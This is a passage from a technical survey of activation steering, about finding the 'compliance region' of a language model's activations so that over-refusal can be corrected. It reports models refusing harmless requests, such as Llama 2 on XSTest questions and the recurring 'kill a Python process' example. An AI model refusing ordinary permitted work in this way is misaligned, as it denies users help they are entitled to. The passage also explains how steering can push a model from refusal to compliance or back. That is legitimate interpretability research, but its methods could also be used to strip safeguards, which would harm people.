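A researcher could also record activations after the answer has begun, or average them over all of its tokens. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They kept the steering method fixed and changed only the text and tokens that supplied the activations. They steered models towards mentioning a topic, adopting a style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. The table gives the share of replies that showed the target behaviour and stayed readable, averaged over three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

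| Text that supplied the activations | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Activations from just before the reply, after the model had been told what to do, worked best. Those from text that already showed the behaviour worked worst when used alone. In Qwen, however, averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better than using the last token of the prompt. The scores overstate performance because they come from the best settings for each option, but a check that chose the settings on separate questions supported the main comparison.

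In tests on 16 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of "big", Ye and colleagues found that activations recorded before the answer steered the model far better than an average that included activations from the answer. A plausible explanation is that the model has to work out the answer before writing "small" and is done with that work afterwards.

The experiments measured steering success, not whether activations fell inside a region, and refusal was only one of their targets. Still, if activations after an answer mainly reflect what the model has written, a region fitted to them would poorly predict what the model is about to do.

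Ye and colleagues also measured how much of an activation is unrelated to the target. They compared prompts that set up a behaviour with matched prompts that kept only the final question and the start of the reply. The activations from the two kinds of prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. In Gemma, steering success was 86.3% when they subtracted the matched activation before averaging, compared with 60.1% when they subtracted ordinary negative examples.

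A region based on distance may group prompts by subject rather than by whether the model refuses them. Two programming questions may have similar activations because both are about programming, even if the model answers one and refuses the other. Matched examples reduce this problem. For instance, Llama 2 refuses some XSTest questions only when its original system prompt is present, so a researcher could compare the same question with and without that prompt. The subject and wording of the question would then be the same in both groups, although the system prompt would differ.

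### Exemplar partitioning

Rumbelow's exemplar partitioning divides activations into many small cells without using any labels. It begins by centring each activation a and rescaling it to length 1:

φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

The centre μ represents the large component that a model's activations share. Without centring, nearly all of them would point in similar directions, and the angles between them would carry little information. After centring, the distance between two activations is one minus their cosine similarity.

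The method then needs a distance threshold. Rumbelow measures the distances between pairs of activations in a sample and sets the threshold at a low percentile of them. The refusal experiment used the 12th percentile, so about 12% of pairs were closer together than the threshold.

The method then goes through the activations once. The first becomes an exemplar, meaning a stored reference point. Each later activation joins the nearest exemplar if it is within the threshold, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The exemplars never move. Rumbelow avoided using a running average of each group as its reference point because the averages drifted as members joined, and a few huge groups often absorbed most of the data. An average may also be a point that the model never produces as an activation.

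Once the pass is complete, each cell consists of all the points that are closer to its exemplar than to any other exemplar. The threshold no longer applies, so every activation falls in some cell, however unusual it is. Rescaling also discards an activation's distance from the centre. In the two-entry example from the previous sections, steering at α = 10 moved a refused activation to (41, −26). If the centre is the average of the four original activations, this point has a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the answered activation (7, 1), measured from the centre, so it would count as a near-perfect match despite being far from all four. To use cells on steered activations, researchers would need to add a limit on distance before rescaling.

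In the refusal experiment, Rumbelow took the activation at the final token of each chat-formatted prompt, using the 1,176 harmful prompts and 1,176 benign ones. A cell counted as wholly harmful if all its members came from harmful prompts, and as wholly benign if all came from benign ones. The table gives each model's results at the layer that best separated harmful from benign prompts.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
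|---|---|---|
| All cells | 162 | 161 |
| Wholly harmful cells | 37 | 91 |
| Wholly benign cells | 119 | 68 |
| Harmful prompts in wholly harmful cells | 99% | 100% |
| Answered harmful prompts in wholly harmful cells | 32 of 34 | 75 of 78 |
| Wholly harmful cells where the model refused every prompt | 23 of 37 | 52 of 91 |

The method separated the prompts well, even though it used no labels. Gemma's harmful prompts fell into a few large cells, averaging 31.5 prompts each, while Llama's fell into many smaller ones, averaging 12.9.

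Part of the separation could come from wording, because the harmful and benign prompts came from different datasets. When Rumbelow grouped the prompts by their words alone into 161 clusters, only 27% of the harmful prompts fell in wholly harmful clusters. This is a fairly weak check, since a classifier trained on the words would probably separate the prompts much better. A comparison with the base models, before chat training, is more convincing. On the same prompts, at most 23% of the harmful ones fell in wholly harmful cells in base Gemma and at most 53% in base Llama.

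But the cells did not separate refusals from answers, although intervening on them did change the models' behaviour. Nearly all the harmful prompts that the models answered were in wholly harmful cells, as were all 68 prompts that Llama answered and Gemma refused. The harmless requests that Llama 2 refused were all on the harmless side. A benign region is therefore not a compliance region, because it can exclude requests that the model answers and include ones that it refuses.

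This can be true even though Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by behaviour at the last template marker. They compared activations with two overall averages, while a cell covers a small neighbourhood. An answered harmful prompt could be closer to the average of answered harmless requests than to the average of refused harmful ones, and still have other harmful prompts as its nearest neighbours.

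A better approach would be to label the cells by the model's behaviour. A researcher could sample replies to every prompt in a cell and include the cell in the compliance region if the model complied often enough. A typical harmful cell in Llama has about 13 prompts, so the estimates would be rough, but they would at least measure compliance.

### Resolution and order

The number of cells depends on the threshold. Rumbelow divided Gemma's activations on general text at several thresholds and got an average of 303 cells at the 8th percentile, 1,237 at the 4th and 4,934 at the 2nd. So the 162 cells in the refusal experiment do not correspond to 162 natural kinds of prompt.

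Finer cells also make separation look better. If every prompt had its own cell, every cell would be wholly harmful or wholly benign, but this perfect separation would be meaningless. Across all layers and models in the refusal experiment, the share of harmful prompts in wholly harmful cells had a correlation of 0.78 with the number of cells. Chat training still made a difference when the number of cells was similar. In Gemma, 23% of harmful prompts were in wholly harmful cells in a layer with 49 cells before chat training, compared with 54% in a layer with 57 cells after it.

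Coarse cells have a different problem. They group activations by whatever contributes most to an activation's direction, which is often the subject of the prompt. If refusal contributes less, programming questions that the model refuses will share a cell with those it answers, and only finer cells will separate the two. That could explain why so many harmful cells contained both refusals and answers.

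The order of the data matters too, because the first activation to arrive in an area becomes its exemplar. Rumbelow rebuilt the general-text cells with five different orders and matched the cells by the direction of their average members. To predict which cells would survive, she computed

D = log₁₀(n c²)

where n is the number of members and c measures how closely they agree in direction, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A cell with 100 members and c = 0.9 scores about 1.9, while one with five members and the same c scores about 0.6. Among the fifth of cells with the highest scores, matched cells had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83. For the lowest fifth it was 0.59 to 0.62. The test did not cover the cells built from harmful and benign prompts, so anyone using those for a compliance region should rebuild them in several orders and keep only the parts that persist.

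### Which examples, and how many

Even with the layer, token and method fixed, different datasets give different steering vectors. Bodin and colleagues compared vectors computed from several safety datasets and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.76 in Tülu and 0.77 in Llama 3.1, or an angle of roughly 40 degrees. But a random third of a single dataset gave nearly the same vector as the whole dataset, with a median similarity of at least 0.966 in Tülu. Adding more examples from the same source would therefore do little to correct a bias in that source.

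The datasets also differed in how well their vectors steered. In Tülu, they scored from 0.73 to 0.99 on a 0-to-1 measure of how many prompts a vector could move towards refusal or compliance. The three datasets used to train Tülu scored about 0.07 higher on average than the others, which fits the paper's idea that a model's own training examples should give the best vectors. But the same three scored 0.09 higher in Llama 3.1, which is not known to have trained on any of them, so something else about those datasets probably made them effective.

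The balance of sources between the two groups also matters. In one selection, a single dataset supplied 41 of the 128 refusal examples and 5 of the 128 compliance examples, so the difference in means also reflected differences between datasets. The resulting vector scored 0.49 in Llama 3.1, while a vector made from all the examples scored 0.95.

García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the best method also depended on the examples. A plain difference in means did better with a narrow set of questions about China, but a method using graded scores and covariance did better once they added code, mathematics and ordinary conversation.

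Covariance brings a difficulty of its own when a group is small. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, but 34 examples can vary in at most 33 directions around their average. Their covariance matrix then has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance needs one. A common remedy adds a small number λ to the variance in every direction. García-Ferrero and colleagues use it to compute a steering vector:

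v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_refused − μ_answered)

Here Σ is the covariance of the answered examples. In the earlier example, the averages were (2, 5) for refused prompts and (6, 2) for answered ones, so the difference is (−4, 3). If the answered examples have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in the two entries, the formula with λ = 0.01, the paper's value, gives about (−1, 11.5) before rescaling. The second entry is now much larger than the first because the answered examples hardly vary in it.

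In a direction where the examples do not vary, the fitted variance is just λ. With λ = 0.01, moving one unit in such a direction counts as moving ten standard deviations. If steering moves activations that way, whether they count as inside the region could depend on the choice of λ.

### Testing on new requests

For a fair test, all replies to the same request should go in the same set, either training or test. They all start from the same activation at the last template marker, so a request with replies in both sets would let the fit succeed by memorization. Close variants of a request cause a milder version of the same problem, so each family of similar questions should also stay in one set. For example, if "How do I kill a Python process?" is in the training set, a question about killing a Linux process should be there too.

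The test also needs a separate accuracy figure for each of the four groups. In Gemma, the rule "a wholly harmful cell means refusal" would be right for about 97% of Rumbelow's harmful prompts. It would be right for about 99% of those the model refused, but for only 2 of the 34 it answered. A single accuracy figure would hide the errors on answered prompts, because the model refused nearly all of the prompts in the sample.

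All four groups are still needed when refusal is scored on a graded scale. García-Ferrero and colleagues found a correlation of 0.835 between refusal scores and positions along their steering vector at the best layer of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. But many of the refused prompts were about sensitive politics, while many of the answered ones were about code, arithmetic or everyday matters, so a vector that only distinguished politics from arithmetic could also have produced a high correlation. A more demanding test would compare political questions the model refused with political questions it answered.

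## Finding region boundaries from the response of later layers

A fitted boundary depends on the examples and labels that researchers chose, and it may follow a difference between the two groups that the rest of the model ignores. Another way to find a boundary is to change an activation a little, run the remaining layers and measure how much their output changes. If the output hardly changes over a wide area and then changes abruptly, the abrupt change marks a boundary. Finding a boundary this way requires no labels, but researchers still have to find out what the model does on each side.

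### Stable regions between two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's. They took the activations A and B of the two prompts' last tokens after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replaced A with a point on the line, and measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved:

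d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here F is the rest of the model, run with the first prompt as context, and α is the fraction of the way from A to B, between 0 and 1.

If the later layers responded evenly, d would rise in a straight line. In a small Qwen model, it roughly did so for similar prompts, such as two sentences about a dusty book that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". For prompts that call for different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", d stayed nearly flat, jumped, and then stayed nearly flat again. The relative probability of the two most likely next words changed in much the same way, so the jump reflected a change in the model's predictions.

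Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one. The second conclusion is weaker because their curves show the change at each step as a share of the total change. A straight line therefore shows that the change was even, but the total could still be large.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages, in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training. Models with random parameters gave nearly straight lines, so the boundaries are learned. The same pattern appeared in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

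The regions are also much larger than the pieces into which individual neurons divide the space. Moving between two dissimilar prompts usually crossed one region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign.

To study over-refusal this way, researchers would have to replace the last template marker's activation in a middle layer instead of after the first. The marker is the same token whatever the user asked, so after one layer its activation contains little information about the request. The boundary may be less distinct in a middle layer. When Janiak and colleagues replaced activations after the seventh layer of a Qwen model instead of the first, the curves still jumped but were smoother.

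Even moving all the way to B (α = 1) might not turn a refusal into an answer, because only one token gets the second prompt's activation and the rest of the context still comes from the first prompt.

### Plateaus around one activation

One can also test a single activation without choosing a second prompt. In an early report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated GPT-2's activations in random directions while keeping their length constant. The model's output probabilities barely changed until the activation had rotated by about 40 degrees. They called this flat stretch an activation plateau.

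When Heimersheim and Mendel started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change almost at once. The plateaus therefore seem to surround the activations that text produces. The researchers warned that the explanation could be trivial, since GPT-2 may behave strangely on unfamiliar activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built more realistic artificial activations by combining features that another network had extracted from real ones. These also lacked plateaus.

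Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*) traced the plateaus in a larger GPT-2 model to the MLPs. They interpolated between two prompts that differed only in the last token and recorded the activation after every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant during the interpolation, but hardly changed when they did the same with the attention outputs.

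A different context could still move the boundary, because holding the attention outputs constant fixes their contribution without removing it. The result suggests that the choice of layer affects how clear a boundary looks, because an activation changed near the end of the model passes through few remaining MLPs.

### Feature-specific error correction

One theory is that models learn to ignore small changes because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The directions for those features can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also adds a little along the others. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.05, a feature with strength 10 along one adds 0.5 along the other. The model would need to suppress these small amounts while still responding to features that are present.

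This theory predicts that a push along one feature's direction should change the output sooner than an equally large push split between two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by measuring the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest turn that changes a later activation by more than a set amount. They turned activations towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two. They then fitted the angles to

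(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions alone, and θ is the angle for the mixture. The mixing angle φ is 0° for the first direction alone, 90° for the second alone and 45° for an equal mixture. If p = 2, the model's response depends only on the size of the push, after adjusting for its sensitivity to each direction. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to go further than a single direction to break the plateau.

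Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B's activations on 30 five-token pieces of web text. They changed the activation after an early layer and measured the result near the end of the model. The table gives the average p for pairs of directions of six kinds.

| Kind of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
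| Direction chosen for its large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Main direction of variation in activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Average difference between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Random direction | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The fifth row is the most useful comparison. Its directions also come from subtracting activations, but the prompt pairs don't consistently differ by any one concept, and p stays near 2. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. In five other models, p was also above 2 for concept directions.

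The effect is consistent but small. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, an equal mixture breaks it at about 31.5 degrees when p = 2.3, which is about the median for concept directions. If the two directions had fully independent thresholds, the mixture would break it at 45 degrees. Imperfect directions may account for part of the gap. In a small artificial network with known features, the true directions gave values of p from 3 to 3.4, and moderately misaligned ones gave 2.3 to 2.6.

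Refusal was one of the 33 concepts, but the published averages pool it with others such as gender, tense and programming languages, so they do not show whether the later layers respond differently to refusal than to the other concepts. The experiments also used fragments of web text, not requests that a model might answer or refuse.

A high p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary searches, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features. They also acknowledge that plateaus might come from general robustness to unusual activations, not from correction of particular features.

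The forum post *In search of natural features* (2026) searched one layer of GPT-2 for the directions in which the MLP most strongly amplifies large signals relative to small ones. In its simplest set-up, the search converged on only four directions, associated with the word "the", white space, the middles of words and abstract nouns. These results are preliminary and come from a small, old model, but they suggest that the boundaries that matter most to the later layers may have little to do with refusal.

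The edge of a plateau also depends on the threshold chosen for how much change counts as crossing it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure. Some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost immediately, so they set a separate threshold for each pair. Halving or doubling it left p above 2, but changing the threshold generally moves the edge to a different angle.

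### The spherical probe

Finlayson and colleagues look for peaks in how fast the output changes, so they don't have to choose a threshold. They rotate an activation x towards a perpendicular direction u, along the circle γ(θ) from the definition of a basin. For example, if x = (3, 4) and u = (0.8, −0.6), the rotation starts at (3, 4) when θ = 0° and reaches (4, −3) when θ = 90°. Every point along the way has length 5, so a change in the output can't come from a change in length.

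To see why low speed s(θ) between two peaks marks a basin, suppose that a block of layers keeps every activation on the same circle but changes its angle from θ to

θ − 0.2 sin 4θ

with angles in radians. The speed is then 5(1 − 0.8 cos 4θ). It is 1 at θ = 0° and at θ = 90°, and 9 halfway between them. The block moves points as follows.

| Angle before the block | Angle after the block |
|---|---|
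| 0° | 0° |
| 10° | 2.6° |
| 40° | 36.1° |
| 50° | 53.9° |
| 80° | 87.4° |
| 90° | 90° |

The points at 0° and 10° move much closer together, while those at 40° and 50° move apart. After five such blocks, the point that started at 40° would be at about 2° and the one that started at 50° at about 88°. The peak at 45° therefore separates the activations that end up near one centre from those that end up near the other. The example illustrates how a series of gentle distortions can produce the sharp boundaries that Shinkle and Heimersheim observed. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and differ from one another, so successive layers need not sharpen the same boundary.

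Some areas of high speed are not boundaries between two behaviours. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studied directions in which tiny changes to a steering vector cause large, erratic swings in behaviour. The vector's components along these directions made up only 1% to 5% of its squared length, and removing them improved steering. Steering along these directions alone often had the opposite of the intended effect. A peak in speed is therefore a reason to compare the behaviour on both sides, which may not differ consistently.

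Speed also includes changes in later activations that make no difference to the reply. If t is the rate at which the activation moves along the circle, and J is the matrix of rates at which each entry of the output changes with each entry of the activation, then

s² = tᵀ Jᵀ J t

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) argues for instead measuring distance in activation space by how much the model's output behaviour changes. The formula becomes tᵀ Jᵀ G J t, where J now extends to the model's output and G defines distances between outputs. Movement that leaves the output unchanged counts as zero distance.

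This is closer to what a compliance region requires, but it is hard to compute in full. *FishBack* (2026), which uses a measure of this kind for steering, calls building the full matrix infeasible for a model with 8 billion parameters. The spherical probe takes less computation because it needs the response in only one or two directions at a time.

### Natural and synthetic activations

The same circles can help show whether an activation resembles those that ordinary text produces. Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations, from web pages and other documents, with two kinds of synthetic activation that are hard to distinguish from them. They made the first kind by shuffling each entry's values among natural activations, which preserved the entry's mean and variance. They drew the second from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations.

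Norm growth is the length of an activation after a block of layers divided by its length before. Natural activations grew moderately and sat in a low-growth area of the circle, often on a small local peak, with higher growth further round. The synthetic activations also fell in the low-growth area but lacked the local peak, and at many layers they shrank. An activation shrinks only if the layers add a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

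A threshold on norm growth separated natural from Gaussian activations well at the best layers. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the test scores a random natural activation above a random synthetic one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column of the table comes from a test on pairs of activations.

| Model | Norm growth at the best layer | Barrier between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.963 |
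| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.938 |

The figures for norm growth are the highest among the layers tested. Other layers scored much lower, falling to 0.69 at one middle layer of Qwen and below 0.5 at Qwen's last tested layer. Anyone using this test on steered activations would have to choose the layer beforehand using other data.

For the test on pairs, Finlayson and colleagues drew a circle through two activations and measured the speed across several layers. Natural pairs usually had a peak in speed between them, which the researchers call a velocity barrier, while synthetic pairs usually shared one basin. Speed near a single activation did not distinguish natural from synthetic activations, because synthetic ones sit in basins too. Finding an activation in a basin is therefore no evidence that ordinary text could have produced it.

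As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth rate gradually approached the natural one. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves them back towards natural activations. But a normal growth rate does not mean the model has recovered the right content. If steering pushed the Python question's activation off-distribution, later layers could bring it back to a state that produces fluent text about something else.

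### The refusal and compliance basins

Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins connected with refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed a refusal direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the token that ends the user's message. They then mapped the space around each token of the model's responses, with one axis along the refusal direction and the other along a random direction. The maps were dark where the later layers compressed the space and light where they stretched it.

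The published maps cover two requests. The model answered "Why is the sky blue?" and refused a request about poisoning someone. In the answer, each token's activation sat in a basin, and many of the maps had a second, shallower basin further towards refusal. In the refusal, the activations sat in a deep basin on the refusal side, and many maps also had a shallow basin on the compliance side.

Finlayson and colleagues then asked about the sky again and steered only the first token of the response, moving its activation into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer. Most maps for the later, unsteered tokens had several basins, and the activations tended to lie in the ones on the refusal side.

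Researchers usually steer every token of the request and reply, but here steering a single token produced a whole refusal. Although the push was stronger than usual, it must have affected more than that token's own output.

The later tokens are harder to interpret. By the time the model reaches them, it has already begun to refuse, and it can attend to both the words of the refusal and the stored activations of the steered token. The later tokens could lie in the refusal basin because of the refusal already written. Ye and colleagues found that activations from finished answers steered poorly, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. To predict whether a model will comply, researchers would need to map the last template marker, before the reply begins.

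The two unsteered examples also differ in both harmfulness and behaviour, so they cover only two of the four combinations needed to separate the effect of harmfulness from that of refusal. The steered example helps by adding a third, a harmless request that the model refused, and its activations tended to lie with those of the other refusal. But steering along the harmful-minus-harmless direction produced this refusal. A harmless question that the model refuses without steering, such as the one about killing a Python process, would be a fairer test.

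That question would also test the direction that matters for over-refusal. The steered map shows an answer turning into a refusal, but correcting over-refusal requires steering an activation the other way, into the compliance basin. The barrier may not be equally easy to cross in both directions.

The maps can also mislead because an activation in this model has 4,096 entries, and each map varies it along only two directions, the refusal direction and a random one. Two basins with a barrier between them on the map might connect through directions the map does not show. The maps show a barrier along the refusal direction, but they do not establish that the compliance region is closed off from the refusal region.

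The larger limitation is that the examples cover only two requests in one model. Finlayson and colleagues do not report a landing rate for refusal (the share of steered activations that reach the intended basin) or how often the model refused when the activation reached that basin. Many tokens had a second basin along the refusal direction, but apparently some did not, which would leave steering without a target basin for those tokens.

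Their evidence is broader for languages. Activations from English, Chinese and Greek text occupied three separate basins in the examples they mapped. With nearly all the context removed, moving from the English basin to the Chinese one changed the script of the most likely next token. A separate experiment used the basins to set steering strength. These results support the idea that a barrier can mark a change in behaviour. But unlike language, which can usually be identified from a single token, compliance depends on the whole reply.

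### What basins and fitted regions can detect

Fitted boundaries and the spherical probe have different weaknesses, which makes them useful together. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of refusals that emotional wording provokes, fits a boundary by training a linear classifier at each layer to separate compliance from refusal, using the activation just before the reply. It then selects the layer where the two are easiest to distinguish. The classifier is trained on behaviour and can score any new activation with almost no computation. The spherical probe, by contrast, has to run the later layers again for every point on every circle, and a basin has no label until someone checks what the model does there.

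The probe, in turn, can detect off-distribution activations that a fitted region accepts. Unlike a flat boundary, an ellipsoid based on Mahalanobis distance rejects activations that steering has pushed too far. But it would accept many samples with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, because their average squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is also the same. Norm growth distinguished these samples from natural activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. A steered activation could therefore pass the ellipsoid test even though the later layers respond to it abnormally.

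The probe can also show whether a difference between groups matters to later layers. If the refused examples are longer than the answered ones, a classifier may learn to detect length. Moving an activation across that boundary might hardly change the output, in which case the speed along the path would be low throughout. The classifier's accuracy would not show this, because accuracy depends only on whether its predictions match the labels.

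Fitted regions do better when behaviour differs within one basin. A classifier trained on refused and answered programming questions could detect a small difference even if the later layers kept them close. Finlayson and colleagues expect the geometry to be more complicated for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts. These are the important cases for over-refusal, since "kill a Python process" and "close a frozen program" differ by only a few words.

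A direct check would be to interpolate between the activations of two such questions in a middle layer, at the last template marker, and sample several replies at each step. If compliance rose from 10% to 90% where the speed peaked, the barrier would be a good candidate for the edge of the compliance region. If compliance changed gradually, or changed where the speed was low, the barrier would be separating something else. Plotting the fitted boundary on the same graph would show how far it is from the rise in compliance.

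## Where a steering operation moves an activation

Whether steering moves an activation into a compliance region depends on where the region's boundary lies and where steering puts the activation. The most common methods move an activation in a straight line along the steering vector, and differ mainly in how far they move it. The activation lands in the region only if the line passes through the region and the method moves the activation the right distance along it.

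### Adding a fixed vector

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. When the model complies, its activations average (0, 0), with standard deviations of 1 in the first entry and 0.5 in the second, and the two entries vary independently. When it refuses, its activations average (4, 0). The difference in means, pointing from refusal to compliance, is v = (−4, 0).

A researcher could use either of two tests for the compliance region. The plane test accepts any activation whose first entry is below 2, halfway between the averages. The ellipse test accepts any activation within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45 of the compliant average:

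d(h) = √(h₁² + (h₂ / 0.5)²) ≤ 2.45

If the compliant activations follow a normal distribution, this ellipse contains 95% of them.

Suppose three refused questions have activations A at (4, 0), the refused average; B at (7, 0), further from the compliant average; and C at (4, 2), off to one side. The table gives each activation's position after steering and its Mahalanobis distance from the compliant average.

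| | Before steering | α = 1 | α = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (0, 0), distance 0 | (−3, 0), distance 3 |
| B | (7, 0) | (3, 0), distance 3 | (0, 0), distance 0 |
| C | (4, 2) | (0, 2), distance 4 | (−3, 2), distance 5 |

At α = 1, A lands by both tests. B stops short of both the plane and the ellipse, and C crosses the plane but passes to the side of the ellipse. At α = 1.75, B lands by both tests, but A moves out the far side of the ellipse. All three activations now pass the plane test, so a researcher who used only that test would see an improvement. By the ellipse test, one of the three activations lands at each strength.

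No steering strength brings C into the ellipse, because adding v changes only the first entry, and C's second entry alone puts it at a distance of 4.

A and B both end up inside the ellipse if α is between 1.14 and 1.61. A fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, so it preserves the distances between them. The ellipse is 4.9 units wide along v, so no single strength can bring two activations inside it if they are further apart than that in this direction. A refused activation at (10, 0) would need α to be at least 1.89, which would move A past the ellipse.

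For the same reason, matching the averages does not guarantee a high landing rate. Suppose the refused activations are also normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, twice those of the compliant ones. At α = 1 the two averages coincide and 84% of the steered activations pass the plane test, but only about 53% fall inside the ellipse.

### Setting the component along a direction

Another operation moves each activation until its component along the steering vector reaches a target t:

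h′ = h + (t − u · h)u

Here u is v rescaled to length 1, and u · h is the activation's component along u. In the example, u = (−1, 0) and the compliant average has a component of 0. With t = 0, the operation moves A by 4 units and B by 7, so both end up at (0, 0). C still ends up at (0, 2), because this operation also leaves the component at right angles to u unchanged.

Setting the component to a fixed value prevents undershoot and overshoot, but it removes the variation found in ordinary compliant activations, where the component has a standard deviation of 1. It also moves activations that would have led the model to comply without steering.

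MERA, a method by Hedström and colleagues, moves only the activations that fall short of the target. The version that Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested in *In-Distribution Steering* chooses a strength for each activation:

α = max(0, (λ − v · h) / ‖v‖²)

Here λ is the target for v · h. With λ = 0, the formula gives α = 1 for A, 1.75 for B and 1 for C. An activation at (−1, 0) is already past the target, so α = 0 and the activation does not move.

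A target of t = 0 removes the activation's component along the steering vector. In this example, that puts A at the compliant average only because that average is at the origin. In the earlier example, the refused prompts averaged (2, 5) and the answered ones (6, 2). Their components along the steering vector were −1.4 and 3.6, with the halfway boundary at 1.1. Removing the component there would leave an activation at 0, which is between the two averages but still on the refusing side of the boundary.

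*Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) reports a similar contrast in chat models. In that study, one intervention left activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while a related one moved them into the opposite cluster.

### The working range of strength

In the example, the working range of α is easy to calculate because the region and the starting points are known. In practice, researchers usually find it by trying several strengths, and a range found for one model can be useless for another.

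Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied how three small chat models respond to factual questions they cannot answer. The models either refuse or confidently give a wrong answer (confabulate). Kazei added a vector once, to the activation of the prompt's last token, and compared the effects of different strengths.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the activations had an average length of about 1,640. With a push of 1,500 towards refusal, the model opened its reply like a refusal on 97% of the questions it had answered wrongly. In Llama 3.2 3B, a push of 300 in either direction took activations outside their usual range. Kazei attributes such differences to the scale of each model's activations and to how well the model tolerates unusual ones.

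Dividing the length of a push by the typical activation length removes the difference in scale and can show that the push was much stronger than it seemed. Kazei's first tests on Gemma 2 2B, for example, used pushes 6 to 25 times as long as the model's activations. One of these turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. Pushes of 0.31 and 0.92 times the typical length turned 30% and 40% into refusals. Random vectors of the same lengths produced refusals in 3% to 20% of cases, so some of the effect came from disturbing the activation, whatever the direction.

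Even when a push is scaled to the typical length of an activation, its effect depends on its direction. In Qwen, a push of 0.3 times that length away from refusal ended 60% of refusals, while a push of the same size towards refusal turned only 13% of wrong answers into refusals. Each figure comes from 30 questions, so neither is precise, but the difference is large. Moving an activation away from refusal does not supply facts the model lacks, and most of the refusals that ended became wrong answers.

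*AlphaSteer* (2025), which describes a method for making models refuse malicious prompts while leaving benign ones alone, also uses a different strength for each model: 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.14 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers chose these settings, so they are not measured limits, and the vectors they multiply may differ in length. Still, using Llama's setting on Gemma would steer it more than three times as strongly as the researchers intended.

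### Overshoot and validity decay

When A overshoots in the example, its score on the plane test keeps improving as it becomes less like a compliant activation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a similar split in what models write. For each question, they took two sensible answers, one that expressed a target concept and one that expressed its opposite. They then calculated two quantities from the probabilities of these answers, P₊ and P₋:

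preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours. Utility measures how likely it is to give either of them.

Suppose steering changes P₊ from 0.06 to 0.009 and P₋ from 0.02 to 0.001. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2 because the target answer goes from three to nine times as likely as its opposite. But utility falls from −2.4 to −4.6 because the total probability of a sensible answer drops from 8% to 1%. A researcher who measured only preference would conclude that the steering worked well.

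Xu and colleagues tested a Gemma and a Qwen model on a personality trait, power-seeking and ten other concepts. As steering strength increased, preference first rose almost linearly, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering strengthened in either direction. The same thing happened when they changed the models' parameters instead of adding a vector.

They explain the fall in utility by validity decay. Training teaches the later layers to process activations in a certain range, and those layers become less reliable as steering takes activations out of it. The formula for this on each side of zero is

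D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)⁻ᵖ

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the usual range, and L and p control how quickly validity declines. With α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.2 at α = 4.

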